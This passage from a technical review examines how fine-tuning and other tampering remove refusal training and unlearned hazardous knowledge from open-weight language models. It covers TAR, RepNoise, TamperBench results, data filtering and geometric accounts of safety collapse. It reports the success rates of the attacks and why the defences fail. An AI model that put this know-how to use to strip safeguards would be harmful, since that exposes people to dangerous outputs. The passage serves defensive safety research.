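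The 65 unlearned models can't show whether the two kinds of resistance are one trait, because their safeguard was a lack of knowledge rather than refusal, and the experiment never measured whether they refused. Che and colleagues did record how often the nine refusal models complied with plain requests, but they analyzed how the attacks relate to one another, not how they relate to those starting rates.

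*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models hardened against fine-tuning. Most of them answered fewer than 10% of plain harmful requests, but attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to between 16% and 96%.

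## Training meant to make safeguards hard to remove

The hardened models that Kuo and colleagues tested come from research that makes tamper resistance a separate training goal. Ordinary safety training optimizes how a model behaves as released, while these newer methods optimize how it would behave after an attack. They can make the model safer after an attack while leaving the released version no safer, or even less safe.

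### How TAR works

The best-known example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), described earlier as the most resistant of eight unlearning methods. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) built it from two nested loops in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The inner loop attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning. The outer loop measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The researchers ran 750 rounds to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge and 100 rounds to protect its refusals.

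In symbols, TAR looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that a simulated attack produces from $\theta$, and the average is over several such attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures the harm left after the attack. $L_{\text{retain}}$ rises when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its internal activations on that text drift from the original ones. The two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

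TAR calculates $L_{\text{TR}}$ only on attacked copies of the model, so the formula doesn't directly reward safety before an attack. That safety has to come from an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which the researchers install first.

Adjusting the original is the hard part, because the harm appears in the copy. If $\theta'$ stands for the attacked weights, the exact slope for the original is

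$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = J^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta'),$$

where the table $J$ records how much each attacked weight depends on each original weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, $J$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid it by treating the attack as a fixed shift, the same from any nearby starting point. $J$ then drops out, and TAR makes to the original whatever change would have helped the copy.

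The measure of harm matters too. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. This worked better than making the attacker's training text as unlikely as possible for that copy, which taught the model to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, so the attacker soon recovered. For refusals, they used direct preference optimization, which here rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

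### Separate controls for the two properties

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with only one of TAR's two stages. The table shows general accuracy (MMLU without its biology-related subjects), WMDP-Bio accuracy before tampering, and WMDP-Bio accuracy after tampering, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Version | General accuracy | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after |
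|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Training against attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both stages (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard alone brought the score close to chance, but tampering restored most of the knowledge. When the model was only trained against attacks, its score stayed well above chance, but tampering didn't raise it. A developer who compared the two versions' scores at release would have ranked them in the wrong order for resistance to tampering. This is some of the clearest evidence that the two properties are separate, because both versions come from the same model and each stage of training mostly affects a different property.

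The third version's score fell after tampering, from 47.3% to 35.5%. Most of the attacks trained the model on biology text, which shouldn't make it worse at biology, so they had probably damaged it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that wherever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous topics low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low as well. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but it could also affect honest users whose data happens to include some of the protected material. Fine-tuning on economics worked as it should, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

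Raising the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 increased tamper resistance. Average accuracy on WMDP-Bio after tampering fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, while accuracy before tampering hardly changed (29.3% and 28.1%). General accuracy also fell by about eight points.

### TAR's refusal experiment

To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three other defences: representation rerouting, RepNoise, and R2D2, which trains a model against automatically generated jailbreaks. They subjected each model to five attacks that fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The test requests came from HarmBench and included jailbreaks, so the "before" column measures resistance to input-space attacks more than refusal of plain requests. "Conversation" is the MT-Bench grade, out of 10, before tampering.

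| Defence | Starting model | Conversation | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |

(The paper's running text gives 61.7% for TAR and above 77% for the other defences, which doesn't match its own tables.)

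Tampering completely reversed the order of the three models built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rerouting went from the lowest ASR to the highest, ending up worse than the model with no added defence, while TAR went from the highest to the lowest. A developer who chose among the three by their resistance to jailbreaks would have picked Rerouting, which was the least resistant to tampering.

Across all five models, the correlation between the two ASR columns is −0.80. This isn't statistically significant, since with five models the correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.88. The negative correlation comes entirely from rerouting and TAR, and the other three models keep the same order before and after tampering. But those three come from different starting models, so their matching order is also weak evidence.

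After tampering, the TAR-trained model still complied with nearly two thirds of the requests, only 8.6 percentage points below plain Llama, and TAR had lowered its conversational quality by 1.8 points. TAR had looked far more successful during training, when the attacked copies came to prefer refusals almost every time. The simulated attacks in training were shorter than those in the final test and used different examples.

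Tamirisa and colleagues write that the ASR before tampering wasn't a priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong baseline safeguard such as rerouting. The combination might give a model both strong baseline refusal and resistance to tampering, and their suggestion implies that neither method provides both alone.

### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether TAR and RepNoise were as durable as their developers had reported. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said each method could withstand. They tested only the version of TAR that protects against dangerous knowledge, partly because TAR's developers had reported only a marginal benefit for refusals.

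RepNoise's developers had found that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their software always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the most successful run sometimes left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks completely failed to restore the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio and that a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the original Llama's score.

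Repetition matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a single run removes a safeguard with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs removes it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A defence that stops four out of five attack runs fails against 67% of attackers who try five times, but an average over the runs would make it look much stronger.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found that, because of a software error, their test attacks presented examples in random orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting the error, they report consistent results for 500 steps of fine-tuning and variable results at 1,000. They had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

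TAR's results vary widely even within 500 steps. In Tamirisa and colleagues' 2025 results, 18 of the 26 attacks left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 30% or lower, but the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also works best against the kinds of attack included in its training. After one kind of attack, accuracy was 58.7% when the researchers had left that kind out of training and 29.7% when they had included it.

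Small changes in how testers run an attack can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning succeeded more often and more consistently when they slightly changed the training settings, or just ran the same attack with different software. They traced the protection that TAR did provide to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning. TAR therefore makes the knowledge harder to recover with some attacks but does not remove it.

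They also found serious side effects that the original evaluation missed. TAR reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%, because the model often wrote nonsense. It also garbled its answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

TAR made the safeguard on the model's knowledge somewhat harder to remove, but it also weakened the model's refusals, even before anyone tampered with the model. Compliance rose from 4.3% to 18.8% on the harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, and from 22.2% to 32.2% on a second set. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its refusal training while learning to resist attacks on its knowledge.

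The baseline score can also be misleading. An earlier release of the same TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when the questions were in the test's standard format, but above 45% when the same questions were sent as chat messages. Its developers attributed this to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve general ability. They removed the text and retrained the model, and the problem went away.

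### Defences in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench's attacks on five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights published by the defences' developers. Only two defences showed any improvement. CRL, an extension of rerouting, helped against accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, its average StrongREJECT score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious tampering, CRL and the undefended model both averaged 0.85.

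TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Some of the drop in the worst-case score may therefore reflect worse answers rather than refusals that survived the attack.

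Published weights could be unrepresentative, so Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings that the original papers recommend. The results were poor:

- Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
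- Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09. Their average malicious scores still came to 0.70 or more.
- TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Several of these methods were not designed to stop attacks as strong as TamperBench's. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. These were Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning has as little effect as possible, and another implementation of TAR. They then searched again for the most effective weak attack on each tuned model, so that a defence couldn't appear effective just by fitting one fixed attack.

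Tuning Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Tuning TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

So these defences can keep the rate of harmful answers low for the first part of the tampering budget, but they don't change the final rate. That could help against accidents, or where a company limits how much its customers can fine-tune. But the tuned version of Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy by eight points, nearly a fifth of its original score, and the default version lowered it by 14 points.

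Across the field, developers report stronger resistance to tampering than outside testers find. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. The different units make the gap look bigger than it is, since 300 steps on batches of 32 examples amount to 9,600 examples. But the outside tests of TAR and RepNoise used the same kinds of attack as the original tests, and the defences still failed.

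### Models that never learned the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues produced the most durable safeguard in these studies by removing text related to biological threats before pre-training, without any training against attacks. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version discarded all of these documents, about 8% of the pre-training data. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

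The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, covering about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what the best post-training defences can withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not change the models' scores.

The researchers found that a test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, far above chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. A low score on these versions is better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a low score on the original test.

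The filtered models probably hardly ever refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction tuning, the stage in which chat models normally learn to refuse, because their tests required only answers to single questions. If so, the filtered models have great tamper resistance and almost no baseline refusal strength, the reverse of the refusal-trained models. This conclusion is based on how the researchers trained the models, not on a measured refusal rate.

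The reversal also depends on the choice of baseline. On a knowledge test, the filtered models were already safe before tampering. They show that strong resistance doesn't require refusals, but not that it can exist without any baseline safety. TAR's ablation comes closer to showing that. The version trained only against attacks kept much of its hazardous knowledge at release, yet it resisted tampering better than the version with the lower starting score.

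O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. Their models have 6.9 billion weights and perform worse than other open models of that size. They stopped the baseline training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so there was less knowledge to filter out than there would be for a leading model. All the tests concern one field of biology, and a stronger attack might succeed. When they combined fine-tuning with a passage that contained the answer, all their defences failed, including filtering used together with rerouting.

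The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and its 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were originally trained on. They think the main obstacle may be good data, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, but they note that nobody knows how much effort an effective harmful dataset would take.

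O'Brien and colleagues also generated false documents about biological threats and mixed them into the later part of training, expecting wrong beliefs to protect the model better than ignorance. Instead, the documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

### Why filtering works less well for refusals

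If removing biology text makes biology knowledge hard to restore, removing harmful text in general might make a model's good behaviour hard to undo. This is part of the idea behind safety pretraining, which tries to build safe behaviour into a model from the start of its training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and released in 2025. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers also bypassed their safeguards. Maini and colleagues had already found that filtering sometimes made a model easier to jailbreak.

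O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the attacker has to restore. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, and a model trained without those documents has no other way to learn them. Complying with a request is a general tendency that a model can pick up from learning to follow instructions, even if it has never seen a toxic sentence, so filtering has nothing specific to remove. This would also explain why a few harmful examples are enough to break refusals, while hundreds of millions of tokens fail to restore filtered knowledge.

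The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two groups of models differ in size, training data and the tests researchers gave them. A fair test would filter knowledge and harmful behaviour out of the same pre-training data, then apply the same tampering to the resulting models.

Defences added after pre-training face a different difficulty, since the knowledge is already in the weights. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that such methods are fundamentally unable to deeply remove some kinds of knowledge or make them inaccessible. They also list approaches that researchers have barely tried, such as training against a wider range of attacks, running that training for much longer, or starting it during pre-training. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the weakness of these defences comes from a fundamental limit or from too little training. TAR's training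 simulated attacks of only 64 steps, and its resistance lasted longer as the simulated attacks got longer, so at least part of its weakness comes from limited computation.

Training with more simulated tampering would still cover only the kinds of tampering simulated. Defences against fine-tuning can fail against changes to the model that need no training, so *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* treats resistance to fine-tuning as only part of tamper resistance.

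## Explanations from the geometry of the weights

A model with 7 billion weights corresponds to a single point in a space with 7 billion dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the point, but a refusal test at release measures behaviour only at the starting point, so it may not show how behaviour changes nearby. For example, the functions $x^2$ and $100x^2$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$, but at $x = 0.1$ they equal 0.01 and 1. Similarly, if harmful behaviour rises gently around one model and steeply around another, both can have a perfect refusal score, but the second will break after a much smaller change to its weights. Several research groups have tried to map how behaviour changes around a model's starting point, partly to explain why safeguards fail and partly to predict when they will.

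### The safety basin

The earliest of these maps comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took a chat model with weights $\theta$, chose a random direction $d$, and measured the ASR at points along it:

$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta + \alpha d).$$

They scaled the direction layer by layer, so that $\alpha = 0.5$ means a change half as large as the layer's own weights. In all four models they mapped, the ASR stayed near its starting level for small $\alpha$ and then rose abruptly, almost like a step function. They call the flat region the *safety basin*.

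Part of the rise in measured harmfulness at the outer wall is an artefact, because the test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, and Llama 2 wrote nonsense beyond about $\alpha = 0.4$. But at $\alpha = -0.25$ it still solved arithmetic problems fluently and no longer refused to explain how to spread computer viruses, so the model stops refusing before it loses the ability to write coherently.

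To turn the map into a score, Peng and colleagues average the safety margin over the sampled points:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[100 - \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha)\right], \quad \text{where } \mathrm{ASR}(\alpha) < 100.$$

Here $\alpha$ is drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and the final score is the mean over three random directions. If four sampled points had ASRs of 0%, 10%, 40% and 90%, the score would be (100 + 90 + 60 + 10) / 4 = 65. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model.

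| Model | ASR before fine-tuning | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral v0.2, 7 billion | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna v1.5, 7 billion | 2.50% | 73.26 |

The four models differ by little more than 2 points in ASR but by 17 in VISAGE, so the basin score contains information that the refusal score lacks. However, the two scores rank the models in almost the same order. The only difference is the order of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which gave one and two harmful answers, respectively, to the 520 requests in the refusal test.

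VISAGE is also a poor measure of how wide a basin is. Its formula leaves out points where the ASR has reached 100%, so a basin with a flat floor and vertical walls would get the same score whether it was wide or narrow. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for later work. Width would indicate how far tampering can push a model before its refusals fail.

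The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. An earlier Mistral version scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 with none. With Llama 2's prompt it scored 85.66, slightly above Llama 2 itself. Some of the safety that VISAGE measures therefore comes from the system prompt rather than the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different prompt.

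### Two models and one prediction

Peng and colleagues claim that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance, regardless of the fine-tuning data. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples. After ten examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100, it was 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, did stay safer, but most attacks succeeded on both models after only ten examples.

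With only two models, a random guess at the order would be right half the time. The four-point gap after ten examples is also smaller than the nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same fine-tuning. Llama 2 also had the lower ASR before fine-tuning, so one could have predicted the same order from an ordinary refusal test. Llama 2 and Llama 3 would have been a better pair, since their refusal scores were nearly equal and their VISAGE scores were five points apart, but the researchers didn't fine-tune Llama 3.

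Even the scores are a bit unreliable. The paper gives Vicuna 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another, apparently for the same model and prompt, and that difference is a third of the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2. Later researchers have used VISAGE anyway. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE scores to compare ways of preserving safety in a fine-tuned Qwen model, and reports 56.1 for its own method as evidence of robustness.

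### Random steps and fine-tuning steps

The larger problem is that VISAGE samples random directions, and fine-tuning doesn't move at random. Peng and colleagues say so themselves. When they wanted to plot the path of a model during harmful fine-tuning, they had to use the line from its starting weights to its final weights, because a random direction would have shown almost none of the movement. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has an average size of about

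$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}},$$

which is roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A cosine of 0 means a right angle.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of changing a model's weights depends heavily on the direction of the change. The researchers added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and established, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions left its safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. They then searched for the direction in which a change of the same size did the most damage. Along that direction, Qwen and two other models lost all their measured abilities at the smallest step plotted. Harmful fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Moving Qwen along the direction of a ten-step harmful fine-tuning run quickly destroyed its safety but left its mathematics and coding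 intact.

The noise that Qwen withstood was large, since changing each of 7 billion weights by 0.01 moves them a total distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9}$, or more than 800. The 100 harmless examples that broke Qwen2.5's refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment almost certainly moved its weights much less. A model can withstand a large change to its weights in a random direction but lose its refusals after a much smaller change in a particular direction.

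*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how far each model's weights could move along two chosen directions before its safety failed. One direction runs from the base model to the version with safety training, and the other is the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The safe range was 13 to 67 times shorter along the harmful direction, a result the paper calls a *narrow safety basin*.

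The researchers don't rank models by these tolerances, but such a ranking can be checked against their other results. They also fine-tuned the same three models on an ordinary task with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

| Model | Tolerance, alignment direction | Tolerance, harmful direction | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Qwen2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |
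| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |

Qwen2 tolerated the largest weight changes in both directions, yet it was the most harmful after fine-tuning. This suggests that the geometry of the weights doesn't reliably predict tamper resistance. The evidence is limited, however, because it covers only three models, and the same fine-tuning may move different models' weights by different distances.

Yang and colleagues go further and treat every direction at right angles to the alignment direction as dangerous. This can't be right as stated, because nearly all random directions are also at right angles to it, and random steps of moderate size are mostly harmless.

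*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B throughout a course of harmless fine-tuning and measured how far they drifted in the direction of a deliberately harmful version. The drift began immediately, but as it grew from 0 to about 6, an automated safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. Llama 2 showed the same two phases, though Llama 3.1 declined more evenly on one of the two datasets. A model's safety can therefore be close to collapse while its safety score is still high.

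### Where refusal is sensitive

Guo and colleagues look for the cause of the collapse in a quantity called *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a model's answers respond to small changes in its weights. For each harmful request $x_i$ and a suitable refusal $y_i$, they compute the gradient

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

a list of how much each weight affects the log-probability of the refusal. Averaging over $N$ requests gives a table

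$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}.$$

A small change $\Delta\theta$ then shifts the model's refusal behaviour by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$. Each eigenvalue of $F$ measures how sensitive the behaviour is to changes along one direction, and the largest is the *sharpness*. If one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 0.01, a step of length 0.1 shifts behaviour by 0.5 along the sharp direction and by 0.00005 along the flat one.

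A table for the whole model would be too large, so the researchers computed one for each component of Llama 3.1, using 100 harmful requests and, for comparison, 100 science questions. Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals, where the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured total, compared with 27.1% for the science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. This suggests that refusal depends on a small number of directions. However, some of the difference may come from the test material, because refusals resemble one another much more than science answers do, and similar answers produce similar gradients.

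The researchers next compared the released Llama with the version trained on about 10,000 safety examples. The extra training made refusal less sensitive, lowering the sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but in the last layer, the sharpness of the component that writes the layer's result rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained on science questions, the same component's sharpness for those questions rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it is lost in the last stage of processing.

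This estimate of sharpness depends on how likely the model already is to produce each word. If the model gives the right word a probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that word's score is $1 - p$. At $p = 0.99$ its square is 0.0001, and at $p = 0.5$ it is 0.25, or 2,500 times larger. A model will therefore look flat simply because it has learned the refusals well, and sharp once it has lost them. The 100 harmful requests also came from the same collection as the 10,000 training examples. So the flattening and the later sharpening could partly reflect how well the model refuses, which the refusal score already measures. That wouldn't easily explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last layer sharpened, so this difference between layers is stronger evidence than the overall changes.

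### The refusal-compliance margin

To see what the model computes, Guo and colleagues translated its internal signals into words after every layer, at the point where it is about to begin its answer. They drew up one list of tokens that begin refusals and another of tokens that begin compliant answers. For a request $x$, let $r_\ell(x)$ be the highest score that any refusal token gets after layer $\ell$, and $c_\ell(x)$ the highest score of any compliant token. The *refusal-compliance margin* is

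$$m_\ell(x) = r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x).$$

If the best refusal token scores 12 and the best compliant one scores 9, the margin is 3 and the model is more likely to refuse. In the version with 10,000 safety examples, the average margin became positive in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The tendency to refuse was still there but outweighed, which fits with the repair taking only ten safety examples.

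The researchers then transplanted signals between the two versions. They ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful request, replaced its signal after one layer with the signal from the untampered model, and let it continue. The share of the margin this restored is

$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar{m}^{(\ell)} - \bar{m}^{\text{tuned}}}{\bar{m}^{\text{untampered}} - \bar{m}^{\text{tuned}}},$$

where $\bar{m}^{(\ell)}$ is the average final margin after the transplant. If the margin were −4 in the fine-tuned model and 6 in the untampered one, a transplant that raised it to 5.69 would have an effect of 96.9%. That is the effect the researchers found for the last layer. The opposite transplant turned the untampered model's margin negative.

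They take this as proof that the last layer controls the switch, but a result close to 100% was almost guaranteed wherever the damage had occurred. After the last layer, the model only rescales the signal and converts it into token scores, so replacing the signal at that point replaces nearly everything that determines the margin. Transplants at earlier layers are more informative. Their effect grew with depth, which could mean that the damage is concentrated in the later layers or that it accumulates through the network.

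If sharpness causes the collapse, fine-tuning designed to find flat regions should do less harm. Guo and colleagues tried such a method, and with 100 examples it lowered the final ASR of the 10,000-example versions from 59.6% to 42.1% for Llama and from 67.5% to 24.5% for Qwen. The benefit shrank with 5,000 examples, which suggests that sharpness isn't the whole cause. Sharpness also hasn't yet explained the differences between models. The detailed analysis covers the 10,000-example Llama, not the 256-example one that broke more badly. Before fine-tuning, the 10,000-example version was about a hundred times flatter than the released model, yet its refusals still collapsed.

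### A theorem about collapse

If refusal depends on so few directions, it is odd that harmless fine-tuning ever finds them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin by calculating how odd. For a random step of length $\eta$ in $n$ dimensions, the expected loss of alignment is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Suppose ten directions have the same high eigenvalue and the rest have none. With 7 billion weights, a random step then does only ten seven-billionths of the damage of an equally long step straight into one of the ten. This is a good explanation of why models tolerate random noise, and it makes the damage from harmless data look almost impossible.

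Their answer is that the path bends. Let $\theta^*$ be the starting weights, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss there and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3).$$

The first term is the direction in which training sets off. It may avoid the sensitive directions entirely. The term with $Hg$ is the bend, and it may not avoid them. The theorem applies when a model and its fine-tuning meet three conditions, which the researchers together call the Alignment Instability Condition:

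- A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of the safeguard.
- The initial gradient almost misses these directions. If $P$ keeps only the part of a change that lies along them, then $\lVert P g \rVert \leq \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
- The bend points into them, with a strength of at least $\gamma$: $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g \rVert \geq \gamma$.

Under these conditions, movement along the sensitive directions grows at least like $\gamma t^2 / 2$, apart from smaller terms. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it should be at least about

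$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. A safeguard could seem untouched for a while and then fail quickly, much as in the drift experiment with Qwen3. However, a basin with a steep edge would produce the same pattern.

The proof assumes that the model starts out matching its developer's intended behaviour exactly, although the researchers show that a weaker condition is enough. It also treats training as continuous instead of a series of steps, and covers only the early stages. The proof has a gap too, because its bound on damage allows for an error that shrinks like $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. The guaranteed damage could therefore be negative at small $t$, where the law should hold. The published proof doesn't establish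 the fourth-power law, although the idea of a bending path may well be right and the argument may be repairable.

Springer and colleagues describe alignment loss as structurally inevitable under their conditions. Whether real fine-tuning meets the conditions is a separate matter. They found the concentration of sensitivity in two small models, but they didn't measure $\gamma$, the strength of the bend, because the calculation was too expensive. They tested a simpler quantity instead, the *overlap score*. For a weight change $\Delta W$, written as a single column and compressed to a manageable length, it is

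$$\mathrm{OS} = \Delta W^{\top} F\, \Delta W.$$

They fine-tuned the two models on seven datasets, some harmless, some openly harmful and some harmful only in effect. When every weight could change, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the others, with one clear exception. With LoRA, it showed no clear relationship to harm. The researchers present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed from the finished weight change, after fine-tuning.

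The same experiments include another pair of models that began almost equally safe. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights started at 1.24 and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion at 1.11. After full fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets, Qwen scored between 2.15 and 3.42 and Llama between 1.38 and 1.77. Openly harmful data reversed the order, with Qwen at 3.98 and Llama at 4.51. Qwen's training used larger steps, which may explain its worse results on harmless data but makes the reversal harder to explain. The overlap score ranks datasets for a given model, so it cannot explain why the two models differ.

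### Two older explanations

In their study of drifting weights, Wang and colleagues mention two earlier accounts of why safety training is fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in 2024 that alignment is only a few tokens deep, meaning that it mostly affects how an answer begins, so little stops the rest of a harmful answer if the opening changes. Several later findings fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning quickly taught a model to open with agreement, and its safety then collapsed. Guo and colleagues recovered many, but not all, refusals just by supplying an apologetic opening.

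Ji and colleagues proposed the other account, also in 2024, which is that models are elastic. Further training of any kind tends to pull a model back toward its pre-trained behaviour, because pre-training uses far more data than safety training. This account fits the results in which more safety data made a model more resistant. It fits less well with the 256-example versions, which had more safety training than the released models but finished worse under full fine-tuning.

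### What could be checked before release

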